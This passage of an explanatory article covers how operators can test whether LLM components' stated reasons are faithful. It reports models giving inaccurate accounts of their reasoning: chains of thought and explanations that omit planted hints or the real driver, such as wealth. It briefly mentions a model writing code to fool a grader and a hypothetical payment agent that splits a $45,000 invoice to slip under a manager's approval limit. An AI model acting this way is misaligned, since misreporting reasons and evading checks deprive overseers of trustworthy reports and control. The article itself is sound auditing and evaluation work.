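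To find out how much the marker matters, an operator could combine the student's financial goals with the rest of the profile from each of ten past clients. If the model recommended her original advisor for seven of these combined profiles, her goals would have a PS of 0.7 among those clients, even if the profile full of unknowns gave 0. Both scores would be correct for the inputs used, but the 0.7 would better predict the recommendation for the next client with similar goals, provided that the operator discarded profiles that could not exist.

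### Influences nobody listed

In one of CHIVE's investigations, a user asked what kinds of goals people set when they stream on Twitch, a video site. Gemma 3 27B had access to Twitch tools and looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", although the user had not named one. The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value of a setting in a different tool. When Karvonen and colleagues changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. Few people would list an unrelated tool's default as a likely influence, and a test that edited only the user's request would have missed it.

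Researchers have mostly studied unlisted influences by planting an influence in the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint made a difference, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used less obvious cues. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the correct answer always came first. The models' answers shifted, and their chains of thought misrepresented the reason. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Reasoning for No Reason*,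 a summary of that study, points out that the prompts were simpler than many real ones, and that a model could copy the hinted answer without reasoning.

Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in 0.0% of its final answers. These figures are approximate because the count relied on keywords, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the gap varies by type of hint and is smallest for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Operators who can't see the chain of thought have only the final answer and its stated reasons, where these models acknowledged hints least often.

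#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual conclusion from hint tests. They argue that a chain of thought has to leave things out because it compresses a complicated computation into a short text, so one that does not name the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model that reads the professor's opinion might look harder for evidence for B, then write a chain of thought that presents this evidence without mentioning the professor. The evidence would still be part of why it answered B.

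They first ran the ordinary hint test on three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that at least 80% of the chains failed. When they then replaced a failed chain with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so those chains had affected the answer. They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that part of a hint's influence could pass through a chain that never mentioned the hint.

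Another of their experiments asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions the hint:

$$faithful@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer and c is the number of those that mention the hint. The result is averaged over all questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast as a sign that the measure can separate incomplete chains from unfaithful ones.

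The 0.9 could arise even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, since at least one of 16 chains would then mention it about 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can name the professor, but an operator has only one explanation on file, and it might well leave the professor out.

The reply is also weaker for decision components that decide first and explain afterwards. Unlike a chain of thought, reasons written after a decision can't have influenced it, so the mediation result does not apply to them. The argument about incompleteness does apply, since no one expects three cited factors to cover everything, and it is acceptable to leave out a weak influence. But if the operator asked for the three most influential factors and the component left out one stronger than those it cited, the explanation answers the question wrongly, whether we call it incomplete or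 unfaithful.

#### Hint tests on stronger models

A planted hint tests an explanation only if it changes the answer, and a model that can already answer a question correctly is less likely to follow a hint. Earlier studies therefore often used only questions that the model got wrong. Karvonen and colleagues could not do this with Qwen3.5-397B, because it rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently across ten attempts at a question from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for LLMs. When it did, the answer key was often wrong, so they had to point the hints at random options, including correct ones.

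A low number of failures on a strong model may therefore mean only that the hints had little effect. Hint tests can still work, though. Karvonen and colleagues collected 150 cases per model in which a hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 50 percentage points. Opinions are also easier to sway than exam answers. In their other hint test, users gave their own view and then asked whether someone had behaved badly, a question whose answer a model cannot simply know. An operator's component is more likely to face that kind of question when it chooses between two suitable advisors.

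A more serious limitation is that success with planted hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved performance by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Objections to testing explanations by editing inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness are unsuitable for LLM self-explanations. They object that these methods assume each factor contributes independently, that LLMs vary between runs and react to trivial changes in a prompt, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. An operator can avoid the independence assumption by editing factors in groups.

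#### Variation between runs

Besides rerunning the unchanged input, an operator can follow *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) and estimate how an edit changes the probability of an output. This answers the objection but requires many more calls. If a component returns Reyes on 80% of runs with the original profile and on 50% after an edit, the operator needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 18 fields this way would take 760 calls, compared with 54 for a necessity test with three trials per field.

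The operator can also claim only that the client's assets made the component more likely to choose Reyes, not that the component chose Reyes because of them. This weaker claim is usually enough for monitoring many decisions, but it may be less satisfying to a client who wants to know why she got Reyes on one run.

#### Sensitivity to trivial changes

Removing a comma can change an LLM's output. If an operator deletes a risky passage and the score drops, the LLM might therefore be reacting to the shorter prompt rather than to the removal of the risky content.

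Evidence from CHIVE suggests that this problem is real but does not make such checks useless. Karvonen and colleagues described each edit by its intention, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and had an LLM agent carry it out again from the description. About 90% of the results held up. But these cases were favourable, because each edit had originally produced either a large effect or almost none, and an earlier filter had removed behaviours with no clear cause. The researchers give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after small changes to the prompt, which they don't expect anyone to be able to predict. A choice between two equally suitable advisors could be just as fragile.

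An operator can measure this sensitivity for the decision in question by making an edit that should not affect the recommendation, such as writing "$2 million" in place of "$2,000,000". If that edit changes the advisor as often as cutting the client's assets to $100,000 does, the necessity score for assets reflects the wording rather than the client's wealth. Deleting a harmless sentence of similar length serves the same purpose for the prompt-risk component.

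#### The effect of asking for reasons

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking an LLM to explain itself made its predictions less accurate. If a component always returns reasons, an auditor can account for this by keeping the request for reasons in the test prompt. The problem is more serious when the auditor adds the request to a component that normally returns only a decision, because the auditor is then testing a different component. Running the same inputs 30 times with the request and 30 times without it would show whether the decisions differ enough to matter.

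Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by prompting for the answer and the explanation separately, but the explanation they test may then differ from the one an operator has on file.

#### Synthetic test inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues are also concerned that synthetic inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit, for example because LLMs tend to favour text they wrote themselves. This could have affected the study by Pawar and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ordinary requests and risky passages for the prompts and was also one of the models tested. If Opus 4.6 had an advantage, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 still ranked their cited risk categories more accurately than it did, on both necessity and sufficiency.

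These objections are good reasons to add controls, but they do not show that editing inputs is useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves need some way to test explanations. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and an operator could not recognise one without tests.

### Whether access to a model's internals closes the gap

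An operator who runs an open model can look inside it, and might hope to see which process produced a decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much this helps at present. They gave an LLM the transcript of an unexpected behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The LLM made its prediction either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

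- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activation at each chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For claims about Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

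| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The results were similar for a second, smaller model. More calls per claim did not help, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings for each tool.

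The tools did change predictions, sometimes for the better. For the misread randomNum function, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading parameter names. In the Twitch case, the NLA made the prediction worse. Its descriptions mentioned famous streamers such as xqc, and the predictor concluded that the model had picked a celebrity. The predictor then lowered its probability that the default setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, although the default was the cause.

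Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools show what a model represents but rarely how one thing leads to another. Among 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly identified the cause in only three. For the rest, the predictor had to infer a causal link from concepts that appeared near each other, and most of those concepts were already in the transcript it was given.

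#### Where such tools have helped

The same kinds of tools did well in earlier experiments called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and an auditor tries to discover it. One successful strategy is to read which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and look for any that are absent from the prompt. The secret word stands out because nothing in the conversation would have brought it up. In ordinary use, the cause of unexpected behaviour is usually somewhere in the prompt, so there may be no out-of-place concept to find.

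Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour and gave two older Claude models only a description of what had happened. In every case, both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. So the tools may not have been needed to find those causes, though four cases are too few to settle the question.

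The negative result has limits. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, whereas Anthropic uses such tools to investigate more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. More complex behaviour may have clearer internal representations. All three tools read activations, and methods that analyse a model's weights or circuits might do better. The researchers also barred the predictors from altering the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The researchers still value the tools for detecting internal states that no other method can reach, but consider causal claims based on them only suggestive.

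The study also measured whether internal evidence helps to predict behaviour, not whether it can identify a process. If two components return identical outputs for every input, only internal evidence could distinguish them, and a test scored on outputs would give no credit for doing so. Most operators need to know less than this. An operator who wants to find out whether a component matches clients on their wealth or on an age guessed from it can swap the age ranges of Patel and Reyes and rerun the component. This is a more direct test than reading the component's activations, and it also works on closed models.

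## From checked decisions to a component's general behaviour

Swapping the age ranges of Patel and Reyes can show an operator how the component handled one wealthy client. The result may not apply to the next client, because a per-decision check measures how the output responds to changes around a single input.

Suppose the component sends every client with less than $250,000 to Patel. It sends the others to Reyes if they are over 60 and to Quinn if they are not. A 62-year-old with $300,000 gets Reyes, and changing her age to 45 gets her Quinn, so her age is decisive. A 62-year-old with $200,000 would get Patel at any age. The component applies the same rule to both clients, but age has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

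If the first explanation cites age, a check will confirm it, but an operator who then concluded that the component matches all clients on age would be wrong about everyone with less than $250,000. The opposite mistake could be worse, because an operator who tested only the poorer client might assure the firm's lawyers that the component ignores age.

### How far a reason extends

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats the explanation of a single decision as a simple rule plus a region, the set of inputs on which the rule should match the model. The explanation's error is the share of inputs in the region on which the rule and the model disagree. A rule that covers only the original input can't be wrong but is worthless, while a rule that covers every possible input has to reproduce the whole model.

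LLMs usually give a rule without specifying which cases it applies to. For example, "I chose Reyes because she is over 60" describes the rule for clients with at least $250,000 but not for poorer ones.

One way to settle the region is to use the explanation's own words. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two scores that do this, both of the form:

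$$m(x) = P\left(f(x') = f(x) \mid x' \in C\right)$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original input x, and x′ is another input drawn at random from a set C. For consistency, C contains the inputs that received the same explanation as x. For sufficiency, C contains every input that the explanation is true of, including inputs that received a different explanation. In the paper's example, a model labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Sufficiency requires the same label for any other photograph with a zebra, even if the explanation given for that photograph is that it contains a baobab tree.

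An operator can estimate sufficiency from a log, without any new calls. If the log contains 50 clients over 60 and 30 of them got Reyes, the explanation has a sufficiency of 0.6 for the firm's clients. Consistency is harder to estimate because the same explanation has to recur. If every client gets a uniquely worded reason, there is nothing to compare, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that verification is then impossible. A fixed list of factors helps here too, because it makes explanations more likely to recur.

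A log may still hold too few relevant cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor who sees only a random sample of decisions with their explanations needs a sample roughly inversely proportional in size to the share of inputs that each explanation covers. If an explanation covers one client in 10,000, a log of 10,000 decisions will contain about one client to test it on. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. In one of their mathematical examples, with 18 features, an explanation either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most about one input in 129 million.

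Some work concludes that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations often cannot audit the explanations at all. *XAudit* (2022), which studies how explanations can help someone audit a model, gives more encouraging results. Its worst-case query counts were also high, but its experiments needed far fewer queries on average. However, it left incorrect explanations, the kind an operator is looking for, to future work. The operator's main advantage over outsiders is being able to make up new clients who fit the explanation and run the component on them.

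### Reasons that fit only one decision

In the Reyes example, the stated reason was at least true of the client who received it. A reason can also fit a decision that the system reached on other grounds. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells each of them something else. They describe how a dishonest service could do the same:

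1. The service makes its decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age.
2. It builds a second model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the second model, and sends that explanation with the first model's decision.

The second model is easy to find because, for any one person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on the permitted features give the required answer. In the paper's example, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. It tells a disguised 62-year-old that it does not admit people in disguise, and tells a disguised 49-year-old that he can enter because it does admit them. Neither can detect the lie alone, but they can if they compare the explanations they were given.

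Le Merrer and Trédan show that a single explanation can never expose the hidden use of a forbidden feature. They also show that if a forbidden feature affects any decision, there must be two inputs that would reveal this, because they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions.

Finding such a pair can take many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 bank customers, then gave some customers the sensitive features of others. Swapping all four sensitive features changed the credit decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that to be 99% confident of finding such a pair, a user would have to test 160 pairs when all four features are swapped and 2,555 when only sex and status are. Treating the pairs as independent draws lowers these figures to about 110 and 1,700. A search that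 finds no such pair does not prove that the service is honest.

#### Does the argument apply without intent to mislead?

The argument assumes that the service wants to hide something. It also treats an explanation as a strict rule, so the decision must be the same whenever the stated reason is true. It requires mutually exclusive outputs, such as "enter" and "turn away", and a system that always gives the same answer to the same input.

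The result about single explanations does not depend on motive. An LLM that does not intend to mislead builds no second model, but it may still describe a rule it did not use, and a reader who sees only that one explanation cannot tell.

The method for exposing the trick works less well on an LLM. A bouncer who says that white shoes are not allowed and then admits someone in white shoes has contradicted himself. But the component's explanation for one client, "I chose Reyes mainly because she is over 60", leaves room for exceptions. If another client over 60 gets Quinn, that shows the reason is incomplete, but not that the component made it up. Quinn may also be a chance result, which rerunning both clients would show. The method also requires that one output rule out the other. This holds if the component names one advisor, but not if it returns a shortlist, which could include both Reyes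 and Quinn.

In other ways the operator is better off than the users in the paper. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a dishonest service could limit or block suspicious queries. The operator can query the component as often as the budget allows. A per-decision check with 108 calls also rules out many reasons that fit the original recommendation but not those for the edited profiles, though it cannot rule out a reason that holds for this client and her edited profiles but fails for very different clients.

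### What a random sample of checks can establish

To learn about the component's explanations in general, an operator has to check more of them. Suppose the operator picks 100 decisions at random and every explanation passes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

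The perfect sample is therefore consistent with up to about 3% of explanations being faulty. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when there are no failures in n cases.

Rare conditions are a bigger problem. If the component misexplains its decision only when a client holds a particular kind of trust, and one client in 10,000 holds one, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including such a client. The table shows how both figures change with the size of the sample:

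| Decisions checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 condition | Calls at 108 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 3,240 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 108,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 3,240,000 |

Finding a rare fault by random sampling takes a very large number of checks. If the operator can guess the condition that triggers the fault, testing ten made-up clients who hold such a trust will reveal more than checking another thousand ordinary clients. The operator can't use those ten to estimate the overall failure rate, though, because they weren't chosen at random.

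Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an operator's check detects only half of the faulty explanations, 100 passes put the upper bound on the rate of faulty explanations at about 6%, not 3%. A check that compares single-factor scores could easily miss half of them in a component where several factors back each other up.

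The bound for a subgroup depends on how many of its members are in the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to age and gender subgroups as well as to whole trials. If only ten of the 100 clients are over 60 and all ten checks pass, the upper bound for that group is about 26%.

Most operators will find some failures. With 10 in 100, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%.

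#### Conditions for the bound

These calculations assume that every decision is equally likely to be selected. An operator who samples only from complete profiles learns nothing about profiles with missing fields. Sampling only cases that reviewers flagged will probably make the component look worse than it is. The checks also have to be independent, so 100 checks on variants of the same client do not count as a sample of 100.

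Findings from a sample of decisions apply to later ones only if the inputs stay similar. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. They recommend assessing explanations again in each new setting. For the advisor component, a new setting might result from a merger that brings in hundreds of business owners, or from a new question on the client form.

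The model must stay the same too. If an operator takes a sample in March and the provider updates the model in April, the failure rate could rise or fall, and the formula doesn't account for that change. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the operator can use it and record the date with the results. Changing the component's own prompt can also change the failure rate. If an operator finds four failures, rewrites the prompt and sees all four cases pass, the other 96 results still came from the old prompt, so estimating the new prompt's failure rate requires a new random sample.

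### Pooling evidence across decisions

Checking each decision separately wastes information if the component makes similar mistakes on similar inputs. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues combined evidence across questions to score the explanations for each question and for a whole dataset. For each concept in a question, such as a person's wealth, they measured the effect of changing it:

$$CE = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c'} D_{KL}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

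Here x is the original question, and the subscript marks a version in which the concept's value changes from c to c′. P is the distribution of the model's answers Y, and k is the number of alternative values. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals 0 if they are identical. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's CE and how often the explanations cited it.

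With as few as three concepts in a question, that correlation is unreliable, so the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the score for each question and the typical score for the dataset together. In simplified form, each question's estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{pooled score} = w \times \text{own score} + (1 - w) \times \text{dataset average}$$

The weight w is between 0 and 1. It is larger when the question has more data of its own, or when scores differ widely between questions. If a question scores −0.8 on its own data, the average is 0.6 and w is 0.5, the pooled score is −0.1. The model also pools the effects of related concepts. If gender strongly affects the answers to several questions about job applicants, the model predicts a strong effect in the next one, though not necessarily in favour of the same candidate.

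Pooling gives more stable estimates from fewer calls, but the score for any one decision then partly reflects other decisions. If one explanation is unusually bad, pooling will make it look closer to average.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
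|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are too uncertain to rank the models. For GPT-4o on the social bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models with several newer generations, so the scores should not be used to judge a current component. The method and the kinds of failure found with it are more useful than the scores.

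In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers (0.64), but its explanations never cited it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03). The researchers suggest that safety training had made the model avoid choosing when a question mentioned a social group.

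GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but its explanations more often hid social bias. On the bake-sale question, it scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. An operator who chose a component by its average score could miss a fault like this, and that fault may matter more than the score.

### When averages and individual cases disagree

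GPT-4o averaged 0.56 on the social bias questions but scored −0.34 on the bake-sale question. That score is uncertain, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28, but a good average does not guarantee a good explanation for each decision.

A component's citation rates can match each factor's average influence perfectly even when every explanation is wrong. Suppose age decides the recommendation for half of the firm's clients and assets decide it for the other half. If the component cites assets for the first half and age for the second, it cites each factor as often as that factor matters but gives every client the wrong reason. In a milder case, Pawar and colleagues found that citation rates closely tracked each field's average influence, although more than half of the individual explanations omitted a higher-scoring field.

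Averages can also hide how errors are distributed. Suppose five of one component's 100 explanations are wrong about every similar client and the rest are perfect, while each of a second component's 100 explanations is wrong about one similar client in 20. Both components have an average error of 5%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set a limit on acceptable error and count the explanations that exceed it. With a limit of 20%, the first component has five bad explanations and the second has none.

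Conversely, a component with a poor average can explain some decisions well. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, show this by comparing the reasons models state with their patterns of choice. They asked four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

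For each model and topic, they then fitted a simple statistical model to the choices on 400 problems:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d is A's advantage over B on attribute f, and β is the weight that the past choices imply for that attribute. Multiplying β by d gives the attribute's contribution to a particular choice. Suppose efficacy has weight 1 and safety has weight 1.5. If A is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety, the contributions are 2 and −1.5. The formula predicts A, mainly because of its efficacy.

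On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the models chose fairly consistently. The attribute they named matched the one that mattered most in the formula only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies. For three of the four models, agreement was higher with extended reasoning on every topic, and for the fourth it was lower on every topic.

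The 61.0% agreement rate probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. Freedman and Toni defined the main driver by the option that the formula predicted. In the 19.6% of cases where the formula predicted the wrong option, a model that named an attribute favouring its actual choice could not match the formula's main driver. If the models always named an attribute favouring their actual choice, they agreed with the formula in about 76% of the cases it predicted correctly.

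Agreement also depended on how close the decision was. In a separate analysis based on the chosen option, the stated and inferred drivers differed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest main driver. An operator who distrusted every explanation because of the average would therefore reject many good ones. But 11.0% is still too high to accept an explanation unchecked just because the decision looks clear-cut.

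When the stated and inferred drivers differed, Freedman and Toni tested which was right by removing each in turn from 314 problems. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. The formula was usually the better guide, although the stated driver often mattered too.

An operator with a long log could fit a similar formula to the component's past recommendations and look for explanations that disagree with it. This would be harder with 13 advisors and 18 client fields, some of them free text, than with two options and four attributes. The formula also keeps each attribute's weight fixed across decisions. If the component ignores age for clients with less than $250,000, the formula will overstate the importance of age for them, and a correct explanation may look wrong. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to run a per-decision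 check, but the operator should use the result of that check to judge whether the explanation was at fault.

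## From one component to a whole agent

Even if every explanation in a run passes its check, the run's outcome may still be unexplained. Suppose a company lets its payment agent pay up to $10,000 without a manager's signature. A supplier sends a $45,000 invoice for five deliveries. The agent's planning component splits it into five payment requests of $9,000, one per delivery. An approval component looks at each request separately and approves all five, each time explaining that the amount is below the limit.

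An operator tests the first of these explanations by changing the request. The component refers it to a manager when the amount is raised to $11,000, but still approves it when the date, description or supplier is different. The explanation passes, and so do the other four. But the company has paid out $45,000 without a signature, which it set the limit to prevent.

The planner's explanation, "one payment per delivery", may also pass. If the operator changes the invoice to three deliveries, the planner creates three requests for $15,000. Every explanation in the run is correct, but none explains why no manager saw the invoice. That happened because the limit applies to each payment separately and no part of the agent adds up payments to the same supplier. The components can't explain a decision about the total because none of them made one.

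Testing each approval against the outcome doesn't help either. Blocking any one of them still leaves $36,000 unsigned, so each approval has a PN of 0 for the outcome "more than $10,000 paid without a signature". The operator would have to block four of the five to change that outcome. Changing the planner's output to a single request for $45,000 is more informative, because that request would have gone to a manager.

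### How errors compound over a run

The payment agent fails without a single wrong explanation. In practice some explanations will be wrong too, and a long run gives them many chances. If each of 20 steps has a correct explanation 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that all 20 are correct is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For all 20 steps to be correct in 95% of runs, each step would need to be right about 99.7% of the time. Few operators could establish that by sampling, since a component that passes 100 checks out of 100 could still misexplain about 3% of its decisions. At that rate, all 20 steps would be correct in only 54% of runs.

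The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If one shared fault, such as a misread invoice, makes all 20 explanations wrong in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% of runs are entirely correct. If each explanation is wrong in a different 5% of runs, no run is entirely correct. Checks on separate components can't show where an agent falls between these extremes, so the operator has to check every step of each run in a sample.

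The 36% is also not the agent's success rate. A wrong explanation of how the agent formatted a date may not matter, and the payment agent would score 100% on this measure.

### What a per-decision check holds fixed

When an operator edits one field and reruns the approval component, the rest of the prompt stays the same. In an agent, earlier steps produce much of that prompt, and the check doesn't test what they produced.

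Many agents keep a memory, such as notes or a record of past actions. If the approval component's notes include "trusted supplier, approve routine invoices", every test of the amount runs with that note in place. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much a record can matter. Models played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or not. Researchers then replaced most of a model's record of past rounds with invented cooperative ones. One model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less.

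The check also doesn't test whether the results tools return are correct. Suppose a database lookup reports that the supplier's bank details are verified, and the component cites this as its reason for approving. If the operator changes "verified" to "unverified" and the component refuses, the explanation passes, even though the lookup may have returned an old record for an account the supplier has since closed.

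Earlier choices are also held constant, including the planner's decision to split the invoice, and they can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a comparison in which coding agents had to fix several bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the results of earlier attempts.

When one agent passes instructions to another, the source of a message can matter as well as its content. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers moved wrong claims, word for word, between the model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A check that edits only the wording of the planner's request would miss an effect like this.

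An operator can test any of these influences on a single component by editing the note, the tool result or the sender's name and rerunning the call. This takes no more work than editing a client's age. The rerun shows what the component would have done differently, but not what the rest of the agent would have done next.

### Replaying a run with one change

To find out what would have happened next, the operator has to continue the run from the changed step. Rerunning one call requires only its prompt, but continuing a run also requires the files, databases and accounts as they were at that step, along with the state of the software, such as open connections and its position in any sequence of random numbers.

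Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily a saved state can fall short of this. They took snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script instead of an LLM. Each restored snapshot had the same digital fingerprint as the original. The continuation still differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

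The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored it, all 24 continuations matched. Before that, five copies of each snapshot had always agreed with one another, so an operator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was accurate. The final grade was also the same in every case, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem. An operator therefore has to compare an unedited replay with the original run.

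Complete recordings have similar problems. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without calling an LLM. Only 42 replays matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised the number of matches to 68.

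Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29 failed replays, the first difference was in the text about when a login would expire. When Liu and Lu ignored printed output, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 with it. Ignoring those differences is less safe when an operator replays a run with a live model, because the model reads the text and may act on it. Matching output also doesn't guarantee matching data. In one case, two replays agreed on every check, but the same password-reset command then left different data in each.

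Editing the agent's history can also make it contradict other records. If the operator changes the payment agent's record to show that the first $9,000 payment was refused, the bank ledger will still show that the money has gone. The agent would then face a situation that could not have occurred, and its response would reveal little about the original run. The operator can avoid this by starting the replay before the payment or by changing the ledger to match.

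The LLM's responses also vary between runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how agents manage the information in their prompts, warns that full reruns take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision and compares several responses to each version. This takes less computation but, like a per-decision check, does not show how the change affects the outcome.

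Other methods do follow it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo one step, continues the run from there and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It was validated on synthetic cases with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is less certain. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, reruns the later steps and looks for replacements that turn failure into success. In the payment run, refusing one approval would not do that, but sending the invoice as a single request would. The company might notice the failure only when the fifth payment leaves its account, although the planner's split had settled the outcome much earlier. More generally, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where an agent's failure becomes visible may not be the step that did most to cause it.

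These replays need many calls. Suppose an operator changes the input to step 5 of a 20-step run, with one LLM call per step. As with a single call, detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 40 continuations of each version. Each continuation runs 16 steps, so testing one change takes about 1,280 calls, compared with 108 to test all 18 fields of a client profile. The operator also needs a copy of the payment system that does not send real money.

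### Reasons and reports need different evidence

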